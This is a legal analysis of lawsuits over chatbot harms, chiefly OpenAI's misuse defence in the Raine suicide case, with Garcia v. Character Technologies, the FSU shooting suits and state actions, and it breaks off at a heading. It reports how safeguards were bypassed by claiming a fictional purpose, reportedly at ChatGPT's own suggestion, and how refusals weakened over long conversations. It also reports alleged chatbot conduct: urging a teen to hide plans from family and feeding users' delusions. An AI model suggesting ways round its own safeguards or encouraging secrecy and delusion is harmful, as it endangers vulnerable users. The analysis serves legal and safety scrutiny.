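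### Terms of use and a sixteen-year-old

OpenAI's argument starts with its terms of use. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that the company says Adam broke three rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for purposes related to suicide and self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also cites a clause in which users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth.

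The terms are hard to enforce as a contract against a minor. California's Family Code lets people cancel most contracts they made as minors, either before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the person dies in that period, their heirs can cancel the contract. Even for adults, the state's supreme court held in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964) that a seller could not use limits in its sales contract to escape strict liability for an injury.

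OpenAI could still use the terms as evidence that it told Adam what not to do. That evidence would be stronger if OpenAI could show that he had read them, or at least that ChatGPT reminded him of them during the relevant conversations. A sentence in a long document that bans a use without explaining the danger is a poor warning for a 16-year-old.

The rule against self-harm also seems to conflict with OpenAI's instructions to the chatbot. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the company as saying its policies "prohibit the use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm". If this covers talking about suicidal thoughts, Adam broke the rule by having conversations that the Model Spec required ChatGPT to continue. The rule makes more sense if it covers only requests for help with self-harm, but then many of his messages, including those in which he said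 how he felt, did not break it.

On parental permission, the Raines respond that OpenAI neither checked users' ages nor asked parents for consent. OpenAI added parental controls five months after Adam's death, and parents still have to find them and turn them on. OpenAI can fairly say that no online service watches who is at the keyboard. But it would also have to show that the missing permission was connected to his death. Parents who believed ChatGPT was a homework helper might well have agreed, so asking them would have made a difference only if OpenAI had also told them about the risks, which is the issue in the family's failure-to-warn claim.

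The clause about relying on ChatGPT's output seems even less useful to OpenAI. It covers factual mistakes, but the family mainly complains about ChatGPT's encouragement and about dangerous information that may have been correct.

### Whether he disguised his purpose

OpenAI's lawyers say Adam repeatedly hid his intentions to get past ChatGPT's warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. This seems at least partly true, since Information Age reported when the case began that he had learned to bypass some safeguards by saying the information was for a story.

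The family's most important reply, included in the same report, is the allegation that ChatGPT itself suggested the fictional purpose. If the transcripts show that Adam used this excuse only after ChatGPT suggested it, it is hard to say he tricked the system. If he had already been using it for weeks, the suggestion matters less, although it would still be a serious fault for ChatGPT to explain how to get past its own safeguard.

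The Raines also allege that OpenAI's rules required ChatGPT to assume the best about users' intentions and barred it from asking users to clarify them. If so, a user who gave a false purpose could get around the safeguards because of a choice OpenAI made. OpenAI has a reason for that choice, since most people who say they are writing a story probably are. But Adam had told ChatGPT plainly about his suicidal thoughts, and his parents say he had sent it photographs of injuries, so there was good reason to doubt his stated purpose.

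Even if he disguised some requests, OpenAI still has to account for the replies he got without doing so. The family says that ChatGPT often gave no warning, even in a first exchange, and that it volunteered some of the worst material, such as the offer to help with a note. A fictional purpose can't explain why a chatbot would urge a boy to hide his plans from his family. To test the misuse defence properly, someone would have to sort the harmful replies in the transcripts into those that followed a false purpose, those that followed a plain request and those that nobody asked for. The defence covers the first group fairly well, the second only if asking was itself misuse, and the third hardly at all.

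### More than 100 referrals

OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Carrier Management. The company presents this as evidence that the safeguards worked, while the family sees it as a sign that the system detected the danger and continued the conversation.

The two sides may not disagree much about how many referrals ChatGPT made. The family's lawsuit says that ChatGPT used the word "suicide" more than 1,200 times but pointed Adam to the 988 crisis line in only 20% of those interactions, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death*. If each use of the word counts as one interaction, ChatGPT made about 240 referrals, more than twice the minimum OpenAI gives. The lawyers may be counting different things, but a dispute over the total probably won't matter much.

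About 130 days passed between the start of December and Adam's death, so 100 referrals spread evenly would be fewer than one a day. On at least one day in his last weeks, he sent more than 300 messages. The referrals may have clustered around the most dangerous exchanges, where they were most needed, or become less frequent as the conversations grew longer.

The rest of what ChatGPT wrote in those replies matters more. The safeguard works when ChatGPT gives a helpline number and then refuses to give dangerous details. A reply that gave the number and then the details would also count towards the 100, even though the safeguard had failed. The Raines say that ChatGPT sometimes mentioned help but then kept the conversation going because of its instructions.

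OpenAI's answer also says Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him. (The people concerned may remember this differently.) OpenAI presents this as part of the history that led to his death, but it could hurt the company's case because it gave ChatGPT reason to think that its advice to confide in someone was not working. A counsellor who heard this would try to find out what had gone wrong and look for someone else he could confide in. Nepal and colleagues found that current chatbots hardly ever do this, so the problem probably isn't unique to the version Adam used.

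Whether OpenAI itself knew about the danger is a separate question. A language model can respond to a mention of suicide by recommending a helpline without alerting anyone at the company. Better evidence that OpenAI knew is Fortune's (2025) report that automated systems identified 377 of the messages as self-harm content. But it isn't obvious that a company legally "knows" something that a machine has recorded and nobody has read. For negligence, the family can argue that OpenAI should have known, because it had built the detector and could have had someone review the flagged messages.

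Detection was also uneven. According to the amended complaint, OpenAI's moderation system gave the last image Adam uploaded, on the day he died, a score of zero for self-harm risk. If so, the family can call the detector defective, but they can't use that score to prove OpenAI recognised the danger that night. To prove that, they would have to rely on the earlier flags and on ChatGPT's reply, in which it allegedly acknowledged what he meant.

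The referrals are of limited help to OpenAI on the failure-to-warn claim, because directing a user to a crisis line doesn't warn him that the chatbot may become less safe in long conversations or may agree with his self-destructive thoughts. Adam's parents received neither the referrals nor any warning about ChatGPT.

### What makes misuse a defence

In product law, whether a use counts as misuse depends on whether the maker should have expected it. This differs from the everyday meaning of misuse, which is using something in a way its maker forbids. For example, a chair manufacturer knows people will stand on its chairs, so it can't escape responsibility for a weak seat by printing "for sitting only" underneath.

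Under California's standard jury instruction, a defendant who blames misuse can defeat a product claim completely only by proving that the misuse was so extraordinary that it wasn't reasonably foreseeable, and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI's terms make this difficult to prove. They forbid people to use its chatbot for self-harm or to bypass its safeguards, so the company has clearly considered that people might do these things.

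Even foreseeable misuse can reduce what the defendant pays under comparative fault, which has the jury divide responsibility by percentage. California's supreme court applied this principle to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a case with evidence that the driver had been drunk and not wearing a seat belt. If a jury set the damages at $10 million and assigned 20% of the fault to the person who died, a defendant responsible for the rest would owe the family $8 million.

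In its pleading, quoted by Radio Royal, OpenAI argues that "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed", Adam's misuse caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part". The Raines would lose if the jury found that his misuse was the whole cause, but they could still win a smaller award if it was only part of the cause. Jurors would also have to judge Adam as a minor, by what a reasonably careful person of his age, knowledge and experience would have done. They may find it cruel to assign any fault to a suicidal 16-year-old.

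An older rule on suicide could be a greater obstacle for the family. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court said that a negligent defendant isn't liable for a suicide if the person understood the act and could control the impulse. A defendant who intended to cause serious distress can be liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the death. This distinction helps explain why the family would want to prove intentional misconduct. But deciding to relax a safety rule isn't the same as intending to cause distress, so the amendment may not bring the case under *Tate*'s rule for intentional harm. *Tate* concerned threats and humiliation, not a product, and a court might well treat a chatbot that allegedly encouraged suicide differently.

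These rules on product misuse also depend on ChatGPT being a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated cases, according to the National Law Review. If a court agreed, the strict liability claims could fail, but the negligence claims and the related argument over comparative fault would remain.

### Three users who get past a safeguard

Suppose a security specialist spends a week combining several techniques to defeat ChatGPT's training, its classifiers and its account checks, and then injures himself by following the answer. His effort and skill are good evidence of deliberate misuse, and a jury could assign him most of the fault. It might still find the attack foreseeable, because OpenAI itself says that the safeguards of any such model can likely be bypassed. The company would do better to argue that its design was reasonable than that the attack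 was unforeseeable. A safeguard that only a determined expert can defeat protects almost everybody else, and making it stricter would mean refusing more legitimate requests.

If a user who gets around a safeguard hurts someone else instead of himself, the victim has no fault of her own that could reduce her damages. The dispute is then about what the company could have known. In a Florida case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence would be harder to use in *Raine*, because the person who died had told ChatGPT about the danger himself.

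A distressed teenager needs no skill to say a question is for a story, and the excuse is obvious. The misuse defence should be much weaker here, but the teenager's earlier messages matter. If he has never mentioned his own distress, the family would have to argue that ChatGPT should withhold dangerous details from everyone, as OpenAI's current rules already require. If he disclosed suicidal thoughts the night before, they can also argue that the chatbot should have treated the story as doubtful. His lie might still count as comparative fault, though it seems wrong to give it much weight when the safeguard exists to protect people in his condition.

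The last user can hardly be said to circumvent a safeguard, because she never tries to. She talks to ChatGPT for months about a painful subject, and it gradually starts giving answers it would have withheld at first. OpenAI could say she broke the rule about self-harm, but only under the broad reading that conflicts with its instructions to the chatbot. Two of the lawsuits filed in October seem closer to her case. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that ChatGPT manipulated them psychologically over several months until they developed psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). If so, it is hard to see which prohibited act OpenAI could identify as the cause.

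Adam Raine's case combines the second and third situations, and may also include replies that involved no bypass. He seems to have claimed a fictional purpose at least some of the time, he talked to ChatGPT for hours a day, and by his parents' account it sometimes gave him harmful answers without resistance. The family prefers the last explanation. They say OpenAI's talk of safeguards weakening in long conversations distracts from its decision to change the rules. This is partly strategy, because gradual weakening sounds more like an engineering problem than a choice. But both could have happened, and a court doesn't have to pick a single failure to find the design defective.

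### What an easy bypass can prove

Evidence that many people can get past a safeguard, and that the company knew it, mainly helps plaintiffs show that the use was foreseeable. It also weakens the case for blaming the user, because a teenager who gets an answer by adding a few ordinary words has done much less to cause the failure than an expert who spent a week getting past the safeguard.

Evidence that OpenAI was on notice has to predate the injury. Wei and colleagues showed in 2023, two years before Adam's death, that specially worded requests could defeat the safeguards on OpenAI's leading models. Their work was public, and it's hard to believe that nobody at OpenAI read it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate published its tests, in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds, in August 2025. That was four months after Adam's death, too late to have put the company on notice. The tests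 could still help to show that similar failures were common, but only if the version tested behaved like the one Adam used.

The amended complaint cites OpenAI's own figures from the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% on withholding self-harm instructions in single-turn tests but 73.5% in multi-turn tests. The Raines infer that OpenAI had approved GPT-4o based almost entirely on isolated questions, which made it look safer than it was. That is plausible, and it fits their allegation that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch before Google's rival model. But the two tests may have used requests of different difficulty, and publication in August doesn't prove that OpenAI had run the multi-turn test by April. The family would need internal records to show when OpenAI first saw such results, or why it hadn't looked for them sooner.

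None of this establishes that a bypass caused a particular death. A failure rate of 26.5% on a set of test conversations doesn't mean there is a 26.5% chance that the chatbot gave Adam dangerous information, much less that the information changed what he did. Reading his transcripts can establish whether he received such information. Whether it changed what he did depends on what would have happened if ChatGPT had refused, and OpenAI will argue that the outcome would have been the same. The company says Adam had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT, and Thubron reports that it also cites a medication that Adam said had made his depression worse.

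That history supports OpenAI's argument about causation, but it doesn't make him an unforeseeable user. A safeguard against self-harm is meant for people who have had suicidal thoughts, and the law generally doesn't excuse defendants because the person they injured was unusually vulnerable.

The type of reply may matter more to causation than how easily Adam Raine obtained it. OpenAI could argue that he would have found information about suicide methods elsewhere. That argument would be much harder to make about months of private messages that allegedly presented the chatbot as his closest confidant and discouraged him from letting his family see what was happening. If the transcripts support that allegation, those messages may be better evidence of causation for the Raines than anything he obtained by claiming to write a story.

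## What courts have decided about liability for chatbot answers

By late November 2026, no reported ruling had settled whether a chatbot's safeguards were good enough. Judges have mostly dealt with four preliminary questions: whether a chatbot is a product, whether Section 230 covers text generated by a company's own model, whether the First Amendment protects that text, and whether the company owes a duty to the person harmed. A company that wins on one of these can defeat some or all of the claims, however weak its safeguards were.

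### The order in *Garcia*

The fullest rulings on liability so far come from a case about Character.AI. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded the app in April 2023 and became attached to chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google, which had licensed the technology and rehired the founders.

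In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. Garcia's complaint was largely about missing safeguards, and Conway's summary of it mentions none that her son got around. Garcia alleged that the app didn't check ages, had no way to report problems and didn't let users exclude indecent content, and that its characters imitated human mannerisms and often insisted they were real people. In ruling on the motions, Conway had to assume that all this was true.

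| Issue | Ruling in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Product or service | A product, so far as the claims arise from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions in it |
| First Amendment | The company may rely on its users' right to receive speech, but the judge was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output is speech |
| Duty of care | Adequately alleged |
| Failure to warn | Adequately alleged |
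| Google's liability | Adequately alleged, both as maker of a component and for aiding Character Technologies |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed |
| Section 230 | Not addressed |

Commentators disagree about whether the court decided that Character.AI's chatbot is a product (first row). Mealey's *Judge: Product Suit Over Character.AI Proceeds* (2025) reported that a chatbot "constitutes a product under Florida law" and that its outputs are not protected speech. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) also says the court decided that the chatbot was a product. An article for defence lawyers on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, says the question remained open. Character.AI made a similar point about the order as a whole, telling a reporter that the court was "not ready to rule" on all its arguments, according to Legal Newsline.

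Each reading leaves something out. Conway did decide that product liability law could apply to the app, but only for claims that arise "from defects in the Character A.I. app". She observed that the complaint contained allegations about both the app's design and what the characters wrote, but she didn't separate them, which would have been left to a later stage. Mealey's went too far on speech, because Conway was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output is speech but did not rule that it isn't.

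The parties had settled by early 2026, before the court reached the merits of the design and warning claims. The settlement ended any chance that a higher court would review the order in an appeal from a final judgment. FIRE, a free-speech group that criticised the ruling, notes on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The order is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and other judges can follow or ignore it.

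### Product or service

Strict liability applies only to products. Character Technologies argued in a motion quoted by George Mason University that product liability law doesn't reach a service or "intangible content and ideas". OpenAI has taken the same position on ChatGPT in California. In October 2026, it told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, "much less a defective one", according to Field's (2026) summary of its motion.

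Many older cases support the companies. Courts have refused to treat the ideas in films, video games and the *Dungeons & Dragons* books as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court applying California law rejected a product liability claim by two people who had become seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The information was wrong and dangerous, but the judges didn't want authors and publishers to face strict liability for ideas.

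The same judges also gave plaintiffs a possible argument by distinguishing the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. They suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also qualify as a product. A chatbot resembles both the encyclopedia and the charts, because people use it much like a book when they ask it to explain a philosophy and more like an instrument when they rely on it to recognise an emergency.

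Conway instead reasoned from cases about apps. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial judge considered a claim that the Lyft app had distracted a driver, who then hit the plaintiff. The judge treated the app as a product because the claim arose from how the app worked, not from any idea it expressed. Courts have disagreed about whether to treat social media platforms as products. One California judge found Facebook more like a service, but he didn't consider its recommendation algorithms. A federal judge in the same state allowed product claims over particular features of several platforms.

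The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that product liability was made for physical goods and that online content and services never qualify as products. A proposed federal law, the AI LEAD Act, would instead classify certain AI systems as products.

Even if a court treats a chatbot as a product, a product liability claim may fail. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed claims that an online gambling company's design had made people addicted, because product liability in that state requires a physical injury. New York law doesn't govern the California cases, but a similar rule elsewhere would be a serious obstacle for plaintiffs such as Allan Brooks, who says that ChatGPT gave him delusions and does not claim a physical injury.

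### Why design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot

The distinction Conway used has since survived a full trial, though in a case about social media. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user and awarded millions of dollars. The companies asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, mainly on Section 230 and First Amendment grounds.

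The judge refused on 9 June, according to an analysis on Mondaq. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform", and had repeatedly told the jury not to base liability on activities that Section 230 protects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court recognised that social media companies' decisions about which posts to show can be protected expression, but in the judge's view that ruling didn't address harm caused by a platform's design. Meta expects to win on appeal.

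Separating design from content works reasonably well for a feature like endless scrolling, which can keep a teenager awake whether the posts are about football or self-harm. A jury can consider the scrolling, which Meta builds, separately from the posts, which other people write.

A chatbot company builds the system that writes the words. A tendency to flatter is part of the design, but it exists only as a pattern in the replies, so a jury has to read them to decide whether the chatbot is too flattering. The faults that plaintiffs allege can be roughly sorted by how much a jury would have to read to judge them.

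| Alleged fault | Could a jury assess it without judging the replies? |
|---|---|
| No age check | Yes |
| No alert after the system flags a danger | Mostly |
| Memory that carries details from one chat to another | Partly, since the harm depends on how the model uses them |
| Flattery and agreement with delusions | No |
| A refusal that gives way when the user rewords the request | No |

Plaintiffs have the strongest case on the claims in the table's first two rows, while claims about bypasses are in the last row. To show that a safeguard was too easy to bypass, a plaintiff has to show that the chatbot wrote something it should have withheld, and the remedy is for it to write something else. The company can therefore argue that the claim seeks to hold it liable for content. The plaintiff can answer that the claim is about a filter that didn't work, much as a claim about faulty brakes is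 about the brakes even though the crash causes the injury. The plaintiff's description seems better when the company itself had decided to block the material. It is less convincing when the complaint is really that the chatbot expressed a bleak view of life.

Conway accepted that interactions with the characters may have ultimately harmed Sewell, but said those interactions were possible only because of the alleged defects. That reasoning fits the lack of an age check, since a check might have kept him off the app. But applied to a chatbot's style of writing, it would turn nearly every complaint about content into one about design, because the design produces all the content. The Los Angeles judge set a stricter standard, requiring that the features cause harm regardless of the content. Many of the ChatGPT plaintiffs would struggle to meet that standard, since what ChatGPT wrote is central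 to their cases.

Goldman calls the line illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He also argues that the First Amendment protects design choices as expression, and that an app can't be defective for lacking an age check the government couldn't constitutionally require. The Supreme Court weakened the last argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on sexual websites. His objection to the line is strong for the last two rows of the table but much weaker for the first two. An alert that never reaches a parent is a fault in a notification system, which can be fixed without judging what the chatbot expressed.

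### Section 230 and text that the model writes

Under Section 230, an online service can't be treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The statute defines a provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. A user who posts a threat on Facebook created that threat, but when ChatGPT writes one, OpenAI's model composed it, which makes it hard for the company to say that the information came entirely from someone else.

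A company could argue that its model only recombines text that other people wrote, or that the user supplied the substance and the model rephrased it. The first argument is difficult to sustain when the model produces new text that matches no particular source. The second is stronger in a few cases, such as when a user pastes in a document and asks for a translation. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court asked whether a website had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. By that test, a company might be protected from liability for a faithful translation of a user's own words, but probably not for advice that the user didn't already have.

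AI companies have generally not relied on the statute in these cases, according to the risk-analysis company Moody's, although OpenAI listed it among its defences in *Raine*. Sam Altman seemed to distance AI companies from it at a Senate hearing in May 2023, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument that year that it might not cover AI-generated text. Neither remark is legally binding, but both are consistent with the statute's wording, and the defence looks weak for most chatbot replies.

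Liability can depend on who wrote the harmful material, as two social media cases show. In *Patterson v. Meta*, a New York appeal court held that Section 230 protected social media companies from claims over the 2022 mass shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. The plaintiffs blamed algorithms that recommended racist and violent posts, but third parties had written the posts. In *North Carolina v. TikTok*, a state court let a case continue because the claims concerned an app allegedly designed to addict children, not the company's work as a publisher. A plaintiff suing over a chatbot can cite *TikTok* for claims about engagement and can distinguish *Patterson* because no third party wrote the chatbot's replies.

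This defence is also in some tension with the next. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeal court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, and that Section 230 therefore didn't cover them. If a chatbot company says its model's replies are its own speech, a court could reach the same conclusion about them. But a company that attributes the words to someone else has less reason to claim them as its own expression.

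### The First Amendment

Character Technologies largely avoided this difficulty by arguing that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words, whoever the speaker was. According to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, the company also pointed out that courts had consistently dismissed claims blaming films, music and games for a death, including the suicides of minors. The argument is that if such claims could succeed, everyone else would lose access to material that had harmed very few people.

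Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young men barred from buying beer. But she thought the company had only drawn comparisons with video games and social media, without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. She focused on whether the output expresses anything, drawing on a separate opinion in *Moody* in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person has made an expressive choice when a company hands a decision to an AI model.

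Many free-speech lawyers think she got this wrong. Goldman says stringing words together is the definition of speech, and the real uncertainty is who the speaker is. Eugene Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over Character.AI Conversations That Allegedly Caused 14-Year-Old's Suicide* (2025), also thinks the First Amendment applies, but says other interests, such as protecting children, might sometimes outweigh it. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* contrasts *Garcia* with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia ruling from the same month that seemed more favourable to First Amendment protection.

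Volokh's position seems the most sensible. People read chatbot replies for information, argument and entertainment, so a government that banned ChatGPT from criticising the president would be restricting what they could read. But that doesn't mean every damages claim over a reply must fail. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), California's supreme court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had led teenagers to race to find a disc jockey, killing another driver. The station had caused the danger by broadcasting words, but the court didn't accept that as a complete defence.

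The harder cases involve accurate information. A publisher normally isn't liable when a criminal learns something from a book. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court made an exception and let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help murderers. No plaintiff has a similar admission from an AI company, and a company whose written rules forbid such help can cite them as evidence that it didn't intend to provide it. Plaintiffs who rely on negligence will have to persuade judges that carelessness is enough for liability when a system tailors dangerous information to one person.

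A court that treats a chatbot's replies as speech might still allow claims about parts of the system that don't depend on what the replies say. Goldman cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that the game Roblox was addictive, partly because it considered the interactive features that draw players in to be part of the expression. That reasoning would protect a chatbot's engaging manner, but it would be hard to apply to a company's failure to review an account that its own system had flagged.

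### Duty to users and to other people

Even if none of those defences works, a negligence claim fails if the company owed no duty of care. Courts are usually reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide or crime. The exceptions mostly involve a special relationship, such as that between a hospital and a patient in its care.

Garcia argued that Character Technologies had such a relationship with her son because it controlled the app, but Conway pointed out that Garcia had cited no authority for this. Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and who can control that risk. Garcia alleged that the company knew the dangers of its technology before releasing it, and Conway found this sufficient. She described the duty as reducing the risk or taking enough precautions against it. She left for later whether the company had done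 so, so she did not decide how good a safeguard has to be.

The killing of Suzanne Adams raises the question of whether a chatbot's maker can be liable for harm to someone who wasn't the user. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. According to the lawsuits, ChatGPT had fed his delusions for weeks, including the belief that she was spying on him. Her estate is suing OpenAI in California state court, in one of the cases grouped in JCCP 5431, and his estate sued separately in federal court in December 2025.

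OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second case under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court step aside for a similar state case in limited circumstances. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, Legal Newsline reports. He reasoned that the state court might decide whether GPT-4o caused the woman's death by encouraging harm to others, without deciding whether it caused the man's death by encouraging self-harm. Since the state case might not resolve the federal one, both could continue.

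Seeborg ruled only on which courts would hear the claims, not on whether ChatGPT had any of the faults the estates allege. Still, his reason for keeping the cases apart is relevant to OpenAI's duty of care. Soelberg's estate can argue that OpenAI owed him that duty as its customer, but OpenAI can blame his own conduct. His mother's estate doesn't face that argument, but it has to show that OpenAI's duty extended to someone it had no dealings with.

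### The Florida State University shooting

The same problem is central to the lawsuits over the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, which killed two men and wounded six other people. The accused student, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty to murder. State authorities say ChatGPT gave him information about timing, location and weapons, according to Martin (2026), in *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for helping plan a school shooting*.

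Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of those killed in the FSU shooting, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Other suits followed. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reported one in August by Reese Gourley, a survivor. Joshi's lawyers claim negligence and defective design. They say the conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to see that an attack was imminent, and that ChatGPT either failed to connect them or was never designed to. They argue that it should have refused to continue and alerted a person who could decide whether to involve the police. FlaglerLive's *Victim's Family Alleges in Lawsuit that FSU Shooter Was 'Co-Conspiring' with ChatGPT* also quotes their claim that the chatbot's replies fed the shooter's delusions and emboldened him.

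OpenAI has filed a series of motions to dismiss. In September 2026, it denied that it could have known of the plan or had a duty to warn, Law360 reports. In an October motion against three of the suits, it argued that a chatbot company isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product. After plaintiffs amended their complaints, it asked the court in late November to dismiss those too, arguing that the claims have no basis in established law (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). No ruling on these motions had been reported by then.

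The argument about factual information is strongest when each question is considered separately. Many people ask when a campus building is busy. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the information in its answers was available across public sources and that the answers "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". If the company were liable for any true fact a criminal later used, it would have to refuse many harmless questions.

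The plaintiffs reply that their case is about the pattern. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports that Joshi told the court the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct. A library also provides facts, but a librarian who had heard months of hostile talk and then a run of questions about an attack might be expected to notice. Whether a company should have to build a system that detects such danger is a separate question. Peart and colleagues' experiments suggest that models often miss dangers spread over many messages, but none of their scenarios involved a planned attack, and the OpenAI model they tested came out after the shooting. The results make the alleged failure believable but don't show that OpenAI could easily have prevented it in April 2025.

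OpenAI's argument that it couldn't have known about the plan answers only some of these allegations. It is a good answer to the allegation that the company should have called the police, if no employee saw the conversations and no system flagged them. It is also a good answer to negligent entrustment, which the National Law Review lists among the counts in one family's complaint, because that claim depends on what OpenAI knew about this user. But a design claim doesn't require OpenAI to have known about Ikner. The plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI should have foreseen that somebody would use ChatGPT to plan violence, just as a carmaker foresees crashes without knowing who will have one.

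*Garcia* helps the plaintiffs in the Florida State University cases. Those cases are in a different federal district, so the judges don't have to follow Conway's ruling, but they apply the same state law on duty. That law refers to a risk of harm "to others", which could include people on a campus. The plaintiffs still have to deal with the fact that the shooter chose to act, because a deliberate crime often relieves a careless defendant of liability unless it was a foreseeable result of the carelessness. The link between the chatbot's answers and the shooting is also weaker if he could have found the same facts elsewhere in a few minutes. The allegation that ChatGPT emboldened him avoids that weakness, but it depends much more on what the chatbot wrote, so it is more exposed to the First Amendment defence.

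The plaintiffs may also point out that OpenAI now has reviewers who can refer imminent threats to the police. In federal court they can't use a precaution adopted after the shooting to prove that the earlier design was defective. They could use it to show that the precaution was feasible, but only if OpenAI disputes that. A June 2026 George Mason University article on chatbot liability lists the duty to spot likely misuse and badly motivated users among the core unresolved issues in this area.

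### The nearest a court has come to judging precautions

The most relevant ruling on whether an AI company took enough care is probably *Walters*, a case about false statements. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI before trial. One of her reasons was that Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care, while the company had shown that it worked to reduce errors and warned users about them.

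The court decided that case on evidence, a stage *Garcia* never reached. But warnings and efforts to reduce mistakes aren't safeguards against content that endangers the user, and a journalist who can check a claim is in a very different position from a suicidal teenager. The ruling suggests that plaintiffs in the safety cases will need expert evidence of what a careful company would have done, since a transcript of a terrible conversation may not be enough on its own.

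Google, by contrast, lost an early bid to end a defamation suit on 24 July 2026. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck had sued over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That case also concerns accuracy, not protection from harm.

The safety claims against Google are newer. In March 2026, the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide, sued over its Gemini chatbot in federal court in California. They allege that Google designed Gemini never to break character and to treat distress as material for a story. According to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. If the case goes to trial, the jury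 will have to consider how much those referrals mattered given everything else the chatbot wrote, much as in *Raine*. A second family alleges that Gemini on a school-issued Chromebook drew their 13-year-old daughter into an obsession and coached her in planning suicide. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that this case reached federal court in California in November. No ruling on the safeguards in either case has been reported.

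No ruling on the complaints in JCCP 5431 has been reported since the planning hearing in July 2026, although California trial-court orders often go unreported. The first decision may well be on a demurrer, which wouldn't test whether the safeguards failed as the families describe. To decide that, and whether a better design was available, the court would need the chat transcripts, OpenAI's internal tests and testimony from experts on both sides.

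## What state governments claim and require

State attorneys general can avoid some of the questions that have delayed private cases, because many of their claims concern OpenAI's public statements about ChatGPT rather than the chatbot's responses to users. Every state has a consumer protection law against misleading customers, and its attorney general can sue to enforce it.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over the alleged dangers of ChatGPT (Gold, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it’s unsafe for children*). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October. Those eight states share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in their complaints. Texas sued later that month and Oregon on 17 November (KLCC, 2026, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers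 teens*), bringing the total to at least eleven states.

### How a deception claim differs from an injury claim

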